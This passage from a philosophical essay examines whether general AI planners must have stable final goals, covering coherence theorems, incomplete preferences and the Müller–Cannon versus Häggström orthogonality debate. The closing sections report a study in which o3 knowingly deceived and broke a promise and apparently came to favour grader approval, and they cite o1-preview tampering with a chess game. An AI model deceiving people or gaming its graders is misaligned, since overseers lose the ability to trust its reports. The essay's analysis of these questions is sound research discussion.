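This refutes any attempt to derive goals from the theorem alone. The argument still works if a system already has preferences about something it can lose, such as money, time or computing power. Circular preferences will then waste that resource, and there will be pressure to remove them. A navigation app has no such preferences, so nobody can turn it into a money pump, and a better app would be under no pressure to acquire them. Shah himself thought there were other reasons to expect goal-directed machines, including that people may build them to get things done.

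### Thornley on preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged even the conditional version in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The theorem assumes complete preferences, and Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent with incomplete preferences must choose badly.

Suppose someone has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and can't say that either is better, because the two lives are too hard to compare. Adding £1,000 to the Lisbon salary doesn't make them prefer Lisbon. It would if they were indifferent, so they instead have a gap in their preferences.

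A gap seems to expose an agent to a money pump. Someone with a £50,000 offer in Lisbon might swap it for the Oslo offer, and then swap Oslo for the Lisbon job at £49,000. They have no preference against either swap, but end up with the same job for £1,000 less. Thornley's solution is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up Lisbon at £50,000, the person may keep Oslo but may not accept Lisbon at £49,000. This rule never makes them act against a preference, because they have none between Oslo and Lisbon at £49,000.

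John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), reply that avoiding losses isn't enough, because an agent with gaps in its preferences may also miss gains. Such an agent is like a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees. Suppose the first member would gain 10 points from one trade and the second would lose 1, and a later trade would do the reverse. The committee would reject each trade on its own, but if it agreed to both in advance, each member would gain 9 points. An agent that makes many such agreements behaves more and more as if its preferences were complete.

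Thornley is right that incomplete preferences don't make an agent exploitable, but Wentworth and Lorell give a good reason why capable agents might still make their preferences more complete. Their reason depends on the agent foreseeing the later trades and being able to commit itself in advance, and it concerns how an agent's preferences fit together. None of these arguments shows that a planner without preferences would acquire them, or whether they would concern the next hour or the next century.

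### Müller and Cannon's objection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) ask whether a general planner would keep its final preferences once it has them. The standard argument that advanced AI threatens human survival combines the prediction that machines will become superintelligent and escape human control with the Orthogonality Thesis, according to which any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both parts but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each.

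The prediction relies on general intelligence like that of humans, who can step back from a task and ask what matters. An adult who plays chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to have fun, and let the child win. The Orthogonality Thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding which problem to solve and may give up a battle to win the war.

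Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo and list thoughts it might have. In arguments about AI risk, it can realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that some things matter more than Go or that it is better to keep a promise than to break it. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary because a machine that can reason about things outside the game should also be able to consider whether the game is worth winning, and humans who do this sometimes change their goals.

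### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021) answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that considering a thought differs from accepting it. A superintelligent machine could consider anything that people can, but greater intelligence makes it less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Similarly, a machine that values only victories at Go would not show a failure of intelligence by rejecting the statement "killing all humans has negative utility", because the statement is false by its standards as long as the number of victories stays the same.

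A machine that reflects on its final goal can judge it only by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser will therefore usually keep its goal, as Yudkowsky also argued, but Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because that means more paperclips. Since the change serves the old goal, Häggström sees no need for a second kind of intelligence. He thinks people change their goals more easily because they are confused about what they want.

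The one exception he allows is that a machine might give up paperclips if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, and philosophers dispute each of them.

### How the two positions fare

Müller and Cannon's examples of human flexibility mostly support Häggström's view. The general gives up a battle for the sake of the war, and the adult loses at chess for the sake of the child. Each drops a smaller goal to serve a larger one, as an instrumental planner also would.

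Müller and Cannon's example of someone brought up to count grains of sand is harder for Häggström to answer. They say that such a person could reflect and stop, which is plausible because a human counter would also want company, sleep and other people's respect. Someone with many desires can judge some of them by others. Häggström's argument about the missing standard works for a planner with a single final goal, but humans, the only general planners we know, don't have a single final goal.

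Häggström could reply that, in that case, counting sand was never the person's whole goal. He gave a similar answer to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. If it switched for that reason, Häggström said, its goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But if every change of goal reveals a deeper goal that the agent already had, no behaviour could count against the claim that final goals are stable. Shah's robot raises the same problem, because a description that fits any behaviour can't be used to predict what the robot will do. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

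The o3 transcript is a small test of the disagreement. Müller and Cannon's list of neglected thoughts includes the superiority of keeping a promise, and the late version's reasoning included something close to that thought when it broke one. It identified the deception and went ahead, much as Häggström's Go player would disregard the Ten Commandments. So a system can identify a moral consideration without giving it any weight. This doesn't refute Müller and Cannon, whose claim is about machines far more capable than o3, but they need a reason to expect that machines that identify moral considerations will come to give them weight.

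The training run also counts against treating a machine's goals as fixed. OpenAI's continued training changed what successive versions of o3 favoured, without any reflection on their part. A machine would have a reason to protect its goal from such changes only if it cared about results after the training, and Højmark and colleagues' study doesn't establish that o3 did.

### Required, favoured or permitted

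General planning requires an outcome that stays the same for as long as the plan lasts. A chess player who plans to buy milk after a tournament will abandon the plan if she stops wanting milk halfway through. But a user can supply the outcome instead of the planner, as with a navigation app, and the system can move on to someone else's outcome when the plan is finished. People also plan without a fixed set of final preferences, since their desires conflict and change over a lifetime. General planning therefore permits preferences over final outcomes but doesn't require them.

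Whether a general planner is likely to have preferences about final outcomes depends on how developers build it. Rewarding a model for results on many kinds of task, with graders that make mistakes, appears to make it more likely to prefer the grader's approval. The study of o3 is moderately good evidence of this. o1-preview's tampering with a chess game also fits, although that model may simply have been trying to win. But this preference is about the result of the current task, and the forecast claim needs much more than that to support the usual worries about AI.

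That limit may come more from the training tasks than from the models. Developers have mostly rewarded models for work that a grader can score soon after it is done. A company that wants an agent to run a project for a year has reason to reward the agent for how the project turns out, and such training would favour preferences about outcomes a year away.
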